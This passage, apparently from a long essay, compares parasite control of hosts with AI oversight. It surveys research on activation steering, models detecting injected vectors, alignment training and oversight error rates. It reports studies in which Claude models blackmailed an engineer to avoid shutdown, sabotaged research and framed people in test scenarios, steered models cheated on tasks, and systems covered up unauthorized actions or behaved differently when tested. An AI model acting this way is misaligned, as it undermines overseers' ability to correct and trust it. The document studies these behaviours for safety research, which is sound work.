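A steering vector is tiny compared with the model. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A steering vector for it has 8,192 numbers, the same as each of its activations, which is less than an eight-millionth of the model's size. But a researcher has to run the whole model many times to find the vector.

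### Persona vectors and their successors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues used this recipe to make persona vectors, which control traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the procedure uses five pairs of contrasting instructions and 20 questions to produce 200 answers.

Izawa and colleagues steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards and away from six traits, and had another AI model score the answers for the trait and for coherence. As they increased the steering strength, the text eventually became incoherent, and this happened at lower strengths when they were adding a trait than when they were removing one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, dropped by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths that made the text incoherent,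 so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem.

Steering a smaller part of the model gave better results. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and three heads in a single layer carried much of every trait. With coherence kept at 80 out of 100 or better, the usual method could reach an average humour score of 17.8 in the smaller model, while steering only those heads could reach 60.7. In two larger models of different design, such heads occurred in several layers, so a single narrow target may be harder to find in them.

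Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories the model had written about each one. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and steered it while it read the descriptions of half the activities. A "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo rating (section nine) by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" one lowered it by 303. By the usual formula, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

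The same vectors affect more serious behaviour. The Decoder reports that a "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often on tasks and a "calm" one made it cheat less often. When the "desperate" vector was applied, the model's written reasoning sometimes looked methodical while it cheated, so reading it would not have revealed the change.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from the others it can play. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, generated 1,200 answers for each, and subtracted the average activation in these roles from the average in the usual character. Instead of always adding the same amount, they then set a minimum *τ* for how far an activation must point in this direction:

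*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* has length 1 and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the component of *h* along *v*. If *τ* is 3, an activation with a component of 5 stays the same, while one with a component of 1 gains 2*v*, which raises the component to 3.

Without the intervention, users who tried to get around the safety training by assigning the model a role succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. In two of the models, the intervention reduced harmful answers to these attempts by nearly 60%, so at least a quarter would still have worked. Scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the intervention might do less well on new ones.

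### Fixed doses and feedback

Ordinary steering is open-loop control, because *α* and *v* stay the same whatever the model is writing. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes it as a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to an error. The paper proves that such a controller leaves some error under a constant disturbance, and adds terms that reduce this error. However, the error here is the average difference between two sets of example prompts, calculated in advance. The method accounts for how that difference changes from layer to layer, but not for how the current conversation is going.

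Lu and colleagues set a minimum for each activation's component along one direction. This works more like a thermostat, since it measures the activation before changing it. But it measures only that component, which is a proxy for good behaviour. In their tests, the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the model's usual character, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers.

Feedback on the task itself may help more. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 paper on models that control robots, reports that fixed steering made the models worse at their tasks, while a learned controller that kept adjusting the steering did not. That controller had to be trained separately for each task.

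### Steering compared with asking

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering a model of 8 billion parameters with simply telling it how to behave, across 50 behaviours. An AI judge scored how well the answers showed the intended behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
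| Types of person, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Steering also damaged the answers much more than prompting did. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 or more. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice. As strength increased, the intended behaviour first became more pronounced, then faded as the answers deteriorated.

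Newer methods do better. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) outperformed prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models it covered, but prompting was still best at making a model bring up a given topic. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varies the steering strength from token to token, as a prompt seems to do. It compares well with prompting for personas but does worse on complex instructions.

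### Side effects

Steering sometimes lowers knowledge scores more than it did in the tests by Izawa and colleagues. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), an automatic method for making answers more "educational" cut a small Llama model's accuracy on MMLU from 66.1% to 24.7%. The 70-billion-parameter version still scored 62.0% with the same instruction, but fell to 36.3% when steered to be "motivational". The loss of accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the method and the trait. Combining traits is harder still. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that simply adding several vectors quickly makes the text incoherent.

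Side effects can also appear in behaviour that seems unrelated to the target. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that even a vector for shorter answers made a model easier to talk into giving harmful ones, though a small correction to the vector reduced the problem. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict such effects among 67 behaviours before anyone applies the vector. It cites earlier findings that the similarity between two behaviours' vectors poorly predicts whether steering one behaviour will affect the other.

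### When the vector pushes the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on many individual inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that this happened to almost half the inputs in many of its datasets, and that some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) later found the same problem with seven ways of wording the prompts used to make the vector. The vectors from every wording moved the model in the intended direction on average, but moved it in the opposite direction on between 29% and 43% of test inputs. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures describe shifts in how strongly the model favoured one answer over another, and a small shift may not change its answer. Still, the average effect is a poor guide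 to what a vector will do in a particular case.

No wording was consistently best, and a dataset that was hard to steer with one wording tended to be hard to steer with all of them. The vectors sometimes pointed in very different directions despite having similar average effects. A vector that works is therefore not necessarily the one direction in which the model represents the trait.

### Models that detect steering

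A model that can tell when someone is steering it could behave well only during tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activity, and asked whether they noticed one. In some trials, he then added the vector for a word such as "dust" to that activity. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A success counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

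The two most capable models in the study did best, but among the others, detection was not closely related to ability. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that also process images. Only Gemma-3-27B named injected concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind (31% versus 3%). When the researchers showed it a picture of an unrelated object, its success on their main measure fell from 35% to 3%.

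A model can appear to detect an injection for a simpler reason. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injections can make small models more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey checked for this in Claude and did not find it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel used prompts to push four open models towards a concept without editing their activations directly, and the models often reported an injection anyway. These models may detect only that something is unusual. That weakens the case for introspection, but a model could still start behaving differently without knowing exactly what had happened.

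Low detection rates may also understate what models can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B could tell injections from ordinary trials only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some of that training seems to hide the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction responsible for refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised a 32-billion-parameter model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no extra false alarms.

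Training can raise the detection rate much further. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injections, and the best detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training. Untrained models detected 0% to 8%. A trained model with 9 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 70 billion. In the one model they tested on vectors pointing in very different directions from those used in training, detection was close to zero.

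Detecting the vector did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. This is partly because strong steering made some untrained models produce gibberish, which does not count as the intended wrong answer. The training also weakened one model's safeguards. Without any steering, it complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training.

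### Recovering in mid-answer

Some models return to the question they were asked even while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a much better answer.

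This model restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and its later attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. The comparison included only one large model, so size may not be the reason for the difference. Asking the large model to stop and return to the task if it noticed it was off track raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%.

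The model probably does not need to detect the vector to restart, because reading its own text is evidently enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model the off-topic beginnings without steering it, it corrected itself more often than it did under steering, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

It is harder to explain how the model then stays on the subject. While steering continued, text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed an on-topic passage of the same length supplied by the researchers. But the researchers seem to have chosen cases in which the correction had succeeded, which would favour the model's own corrections. They also counted only recoveries that the model announced, so the true recovery rate could be higher.

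This resembles the robust behaviour that might protect an animal from a parasite (section seven), but it would interfere with helpful as well as harmful steering. McKenzie and colleagues also cite work in which steering had less effect on larger models. The models in these studies are much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026, which could detect steering and recover from it considerably more often.

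### Who has to find the direction

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which in practice means working for its developer or using a model whose parameters are public. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude because outsiders lack this access.

Once a researcher has access to a model's internal activity, much of the work is routine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract a persona vector from a plain description of a trait. Lu and colleagues had one AI model write the role instructions and another check whether the answers fitted the roles. A researcher can do all this without understanding most of what happens inside the model.

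The researcher still has to choose a layer and a strength, usually by trying many combinations and having a person or a program judge the answers. Bas and Novak tested whether the distance between the two average activations could predict how well a vector would work, which would have reduced this trial and error, but they found almost no correlation (−0.05). Finding a good vector therefore still requires judging answers, even though applying it while the model runs does not.

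Labelling examples is easy for cheerfulness, which anyone can recognise, but much harder for honesty about matters that people cannot check. If the person choosing the "honest" examples picks those that sound honest, the difference of means will point towards sounding honest, and adding more of that vector will make the model more convincing without making it more truthful.

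## Which features of parasite control carry over to AI oversight

At least seven features help explain how parasites control hosts far more complex than themselves. Some also apply to AI developers, who have much better access to a model's internals than a parasite has to its host's. Others carry over badly or not at all.

| Feature | What it does for the parasite | Closest counterpart in AI | Does it carry over? |
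|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | One behaviour is enough | Training against one known fault | Yes, for that fault |
| Fixed circuits | The host supplies the behaviour | Abilities and characters learned in pre-training | Partly |
| Co-evolution with one host | Selection fits the control to that host | Experience with earlier models | Poorly |
| Direct access to internals | Chemicals bypass the host's senses | Access to every number in a model | Yes, but with little understanding |
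| Indifference to damage | The host need only last long enough | Crippling a model or shutting it down | Only in tests and emergencies |
| Host does not model its controller | No planned resistance | Models that know nothing about their oversight | No |
| Tolerance of failure | A few successes are enough | Discarding bad models before release | In development, not in use |

### One behaviour or a whole character

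A hairworm only needs its cricket to enter water once. It would gain little from controlling how the cricket feeds or courts, so a crude controller is enough. AI developers sometimes have a target almost as narrow, such as making a model resist one particular trick for getting around its safety training. But they usually want to shape a model's behaviour much more broadly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have, and is 20,000 words long, according to the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

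Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they depend on training in some situations to improve behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data reduced it to about 1%.

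However, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can remove the visible signs of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

Examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice worked better. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, and without this step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

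These results are good evidence that alignment training can generalise, but they do not show that it usually does. They come mainly from small and medium-sized models, and the audits cover a limited set of faults. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Influence that narrow is no disadvantage to a parasite, but a developer may release a model that behaves well only in situations like those in its training.

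### Behaviour the host already has

The fly fungus doesn't have to build a circuit for walking, because flies already have one. Weak supervision of AI seems to work similarly when a supervisor's flawed labels bring out something the stronger model has already learned (section nine).

A model's character may also come partly from what it learned before safety training. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on how AIs behave in the text it first learned from, including science fiction. They therefore trained models on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced misbehaviour in the tests even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger mixture of stories and documents about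 the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. A supervisor who looks only at the alignment training examples therefore cannot tell what a model will learn from them.

A parasite can rely on its host's circuits because they vary little between animals and change slowly over generations. Copies of an AI model are identical, but each new model forms its own internal structure during training, so developers have to find out again what it contains. They may also need a behaviour that the model doesn't have. The barnacle that makes crabs tend its eggs depends on the crabs' existing routine for brood care, and nobody has found a ready-made routine in AI models for doing what a supervisor really wants.

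### When the host changes first

The South Carolina zombie-ant fungus could kill an ant that was not its natural host but did not make it bite (section four). Natural selection presumably adapted the fungus to its own hosts over a very long time. AI developers have had only a few years to work out how to control their systems, and they keep changing those systems.

Safety training can quickly go out of date, as it did with Claude 4. Nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which had been enough while people mostly chatted with models but did not prepare it to act on its own with tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to some of the training conversations. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in tests improved faster.

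Some methods carry over between models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that their best fixes for common faults still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging, but models differ in more than size. When models went from chatting to acting, they gained new abilities, and nobody can test today's methods on abilities that no model has yet.

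In the tapeworm experiments, manipulation seemed able to evolve faster than the host's resistance (section seven), but AI systems may change faster than the methods for controlling them.

### Reading the numbers without understanding them

The jewel wasp finds a cockroach's brain by touch and injects venom into it. Developers have far better access to an AI model, since they can record and change every number in it. But *The Story So Far*, an introduction to research on the insides of AI models, describes language models as "grown, not built". Training produces a working system without anyone designing its parts, so developers have only a limited understanding of the model even though they can inspect all of it.

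This access is becoming more important because developers are learning less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of what happens inside models, but now gives more attention to catching and explaining bad behaviour. A team at Google DeepMind has made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

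A controller may not need to fully understand the agent it controls. The wasp doesn't understand the cockroach's brain; its venom evolved through natural selection, which kept the variants that worked. Developers can also try many interventions and keep the successful ones, as they do when they choose a steering vector. But they need a reliable way to recognise success, which is difficult if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

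### A host that knows about its controller

A cockroach kicks at a wasp it can see, but there is no evidence that a stung cockroach or an infected ant understands what is controlling it. Such understanding could help a host resist. For example, a cricket that knew about hairworms could stay away from ponds.

AI models learn from human writing, which includes descriptions of how people test and control AI. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that the pre-training data could not include it. Each new generation of models can be trained on more descriptions of its predecessors' tests. Learning about a test doesn't make a model inclined to cheat, but Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

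Direct access to a model's internal activity can help here. Nanda and colleagues describe how Lindsey's team steered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to counter its awareness of being tested. As far as anyone knows, no parasite has ever needed to do anything like this. Steering may not keep working, since some models can sometimes detect it (section ten).

### Damage that a parasite can afford

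The zombie-ant fungus fills much of its host's head and damages its jaw muscles, but the ant only has to survive until it bites. AI developers want a model that keeps doing useful work. Chen and Macosko (2026) note in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that training on human feedback often lowers scores on some standard tests, even though people rate the resulting model as safer and more useful. A small loss like this may be worth accepting. Few people would use a method that made a model safe by ruining its reasoning, and a competitor could offer a more capable model without it.

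In an emergency, a developer may be willing to do more damage to a model. Shutting it down removes all its useful abilities, but requires little understanding of how it works and may be the best choice if it is doing harm. Developers can also damage a copy of the model in an experiment and keep the original intact, which a wasp can't do with a cockroach.

### One success in 10,000, or no failures in 1,000

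Suppose a parasite produces 10,000 offspring, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the next host and breeding. On average, 9,999 will fail and one will succeed, which is enough to keep the population steady if the parasite can breed alone.

Now suppose an overseer makes the wrong decision only once in 100 times, and that a single wrong decision would be disastrous. The chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without an error is

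0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

A parasite can persist even if 99.99% of its offspring fail. An overseer who must get all of 1,000 decisions right, and who gets each one right 99% of the time, will almost certainly fail. To have even a 50% chance of success, the overseer could get only about one decision in 1,440 wrong.

Most errors in AI oversight are not disastrous. If an overseer errs on 1% of decisions and one error in 1,000 is disastrous, it has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster over 1,000 decisions. Over a million decisions, that chance falls to about 0.005%, and a widely used model may make far more decisions than that.

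Adding a second overseer can help a lot. If each misses 1% of problems and their errors are independent, both will miss the same problem once in 10,000 times. The chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without both missing a problem then rises to about 90%. But if a tenth of each overseer's errors come from a shared blind spot, that chance cannot exceed 37%. These figures also assume that errors happen by chance, and a model that searched for the overseers' weaknesses could make errors more frequent.

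Developers can tolerate many failures before release because they can discard a bad model and train another. This is the part of the process most like natural selection. But natural selection depends on whether parasites actually reproduce, while developers have to judge models by test results, and a model that merely looks safe can pass the tests.

### What developers can do that parasites cannot

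Unlike parasites, developers build the system they want to control. They choose what it learns from, which tools it can use and whether to release it. If something goes wrong, they can often retrain it or return to an earlier version. Parasites can evolve better methods over generations, but an individual parasite that fails to control its host rarely gets another chance.

Developers can also repeat a test thousands of times with identical copies of a model. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs, about 3,000 runs will give them a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. This works well for finding rare faults, provided that the test is realistic and the model doesn't behave differently because it detects the test.

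Other AI systems can do some of the work of correcting a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on the target model, in training runs that usually lasted about 30 minutes. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results.

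This is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research when success is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public tests for them already existed, so deciding whether a fix worked did not depend on fallible human judgment. Supervising a system whose work people cannot check is a different problem, because an AI researcher's mistakes or deliberate deception could go unnoticed.

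### A controller inside the brain

The human brain may contain a better model for AI oversight than any parasite. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up over 90% of the brain. It starts with little useful knowledge and learns about the world during a person's life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are largely innate. It sends rewards and other signals that influence what the learning subsystem learns to seek or avoid.

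The steering subsystem has no direct access to the concepts that the cortex learns. It can respond to low nutrient levels, but it has no innate way to detect debt or popularity. Genes can't wire it to the neurons that represent debt, because those neurons take on that role only through learning. So it has its own simple senses. In mice, a brainstem circuit detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird, and makes the mouse run.

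People can still feel ashamed of being in debt, so the learning and steering parts must somehow connect innate reactions to learned ideas. According to an essay in Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning part are trained to predict how the steering part will react. In one of his examples, a baby may laugh when tickled because it detects a slight danger while otherwise feeling safe. As the child grows, the predicting circuits come to recognise the same combination in jokes and awkward conversations, so the steering part does not need to understand the joke. According to the essay, neuroscience offers some support for this theory, but its details are far from validated.

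If Byrnes is right, a small controller can guide a much larger learner for decades without understanding most of what the learner knows. The controller's signals continue throughout life, while most parasites in the earlier sections seem to act without checking what the host does. But this controller, the steering subsystem, is simple only in some ways. Chen and Macosko report that neuron types in the mouse brain are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex has many more neurons but fewer types. They take this as a sign that the steering subsystem contains much innate, specialised design. Byrnes inspired their division of the brain, so their agreement with him is not independent support, but the cell counts come from separate work.

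This suggests that rewards for AI may need to be much more elaborate than they are now. Chen and Macosko argue that current models lack anything like the many opposing drives that keep an animal's behaviour in balance. Byrnes expects developers to give future brain-like AI a drive for curiosity, because it would probably need one to become intelligent, but they would have less reason to include the instincts behind love or guilt. Some sociopaths understand the world perfectly well without the usual social instincts, so an AI could presumably be capable without them too. A drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants would be ideal, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to build one.

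The steering subsystem also makes mistakes when the surroundings change. Caribou time their migration by day length, but the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate has warmed, day length has become a worse guide to when those plants grow, yet caribou still follow it. People seek out sugar, a drive that was more useful when food was scarce. Both are failures of a proxy cue, like a mantis's attraction to asphalt.

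Byrnes worries that a sufficiently clever learning part could undermine the part that steers it, and then keep whatever values it had at the time. People can already interfere with their own drives to some extent. Chen and Macosko describe how GLP-1 drugs, which act on both parts of the brain, can reduce the urge to use addictive substances. A person who takes one to stop drinking uses learned knowledge to weaken an innate reward. This usually helps the person, but an AI that could do the same might remove a drive its developers wanted it to keep.

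He sees two possible remedies. Developers could make the steering part of an AI more complex than a brainstem, by building it from several weaker AI systems that inspect the stronger one and run faster than it does. They could also try to give the AI an early motive not to undermine its steering. He is not confident that either would work.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, the steering and learning parts of a brain belong to the same animal and survive or die together, so their relationship is closer to that of Hinton's mother and baby than to that of a parasite and its host. The Asterisk essay suggests that research on the steering subsystem could turn Hinton's idea into a research programme, but warns that even a perfect understanding of it might not extend to artificial superintelligence. Second, Byrnes expects the most capable future AI to learn continuously, much as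 a brain does, and does not think today's language models will develop that far. If he is wrong, his account may be less useful for overseeing them.

### What an ant could ask for

Even if a stronger agent always obeyed its controller, the controller would still have to give it suitable instructions. Conitzer's ants want their humans to look after them in general, but they have no concepts for most of what humans could do.

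In addition to the examples in section one, Conitzer imagines humans who are allowed only to give ants information. These humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, though the ants can't always escape even when warned. The humans can't explain infection to them, so the ants are helpless against a fungus. This resembles proposals to build an AI that answers questions but never acts. Such an AI might be safer, but people could use its answers only as far as they understood them.

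Another group of humans may do anything except change what the ants hold sacred, such as the structure of an ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories and devote themselves to protecting the ants on Earth. The ants are safe, but they can never live on another planet because that would require a slightly different ant hill. Protecting what the ants valued at the start has kept them from gaining something they might have valued later.

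In the last scenario, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop more quickly. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaningful answer, because ants that could understand such a choice would no longer be the ants they are now. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure and minimise their pain, but that would be the council's own idea of what is good for them.

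People could perhaps ask an AI just to do what is right. Conitzer thinks this would be more reassuring if there are objective facts about right and wrong, because a superintelligent AI might be better than people at discovering them. The AI would still have to act on what it found, and people might not like the answer.

The comparison with ants probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because people, unlike ants, can ask for a result without knowing how to achieve it. Someone in the fourteenth century could have asked for an end to the plague without knowing about bacteria, and would have recognised success when people stopped dying. But they could not have foreseen every harmful way of ending the plague, and would have struggled to judge a cure whose side effects appeared only decades later.

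Conitzer accepts that researchers may be preparing for a less extreme kind of AI. It might be only somewhat more intelligent than people, who could then understand its proposals with enough time and help. Or it might far exceed people at engineering, for example, but understand other things less well. He finds the second possibility more realistic, and thinks existing alignment methods could be valuable there even if they fail with an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants.

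### How far parasites count as evidence

Parasites offer a reasonable case for hope about AI oversight. Viruses and fungi have no brains, yet they can direct animals that do, even when this kills the animal. They don't need to understand their hosts or match their complexity, because changing a hormone or a few neurons can be enough. Such control has also evolved many times, so it does not depend on a single accident. Developers can plan, and they have far better access to their systems than parasites have to their hosts, so they might reasonably expect to find similar points of control in AI. They could use these for limited purposes, such as stopping a model from acting at all, without solving the whole problem of giving it good values.

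The evidence from parasites may not carry over to AI oversight. A caterpillar doesn't use its nervous system to work out what the virus is doing and stop it, so the difference in complexity between them is a poor measure of how hard the caterpillar is to control (section eight). The virus is also the product of a very long search (section one), which could continue even if almost every attempt failed.

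Success with current AI models may be weak evidence for a similar reason. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. Methods that work on a model that is not trying to resist them may fail on one that is.

Parasites would be much stronger evidence if they could keep control of a host that understood them and wanted to get rid of them. Humans are the only hosts known to study their parasites, and they have responded by cooking meat, filtering water and developing drugs that kill worms.
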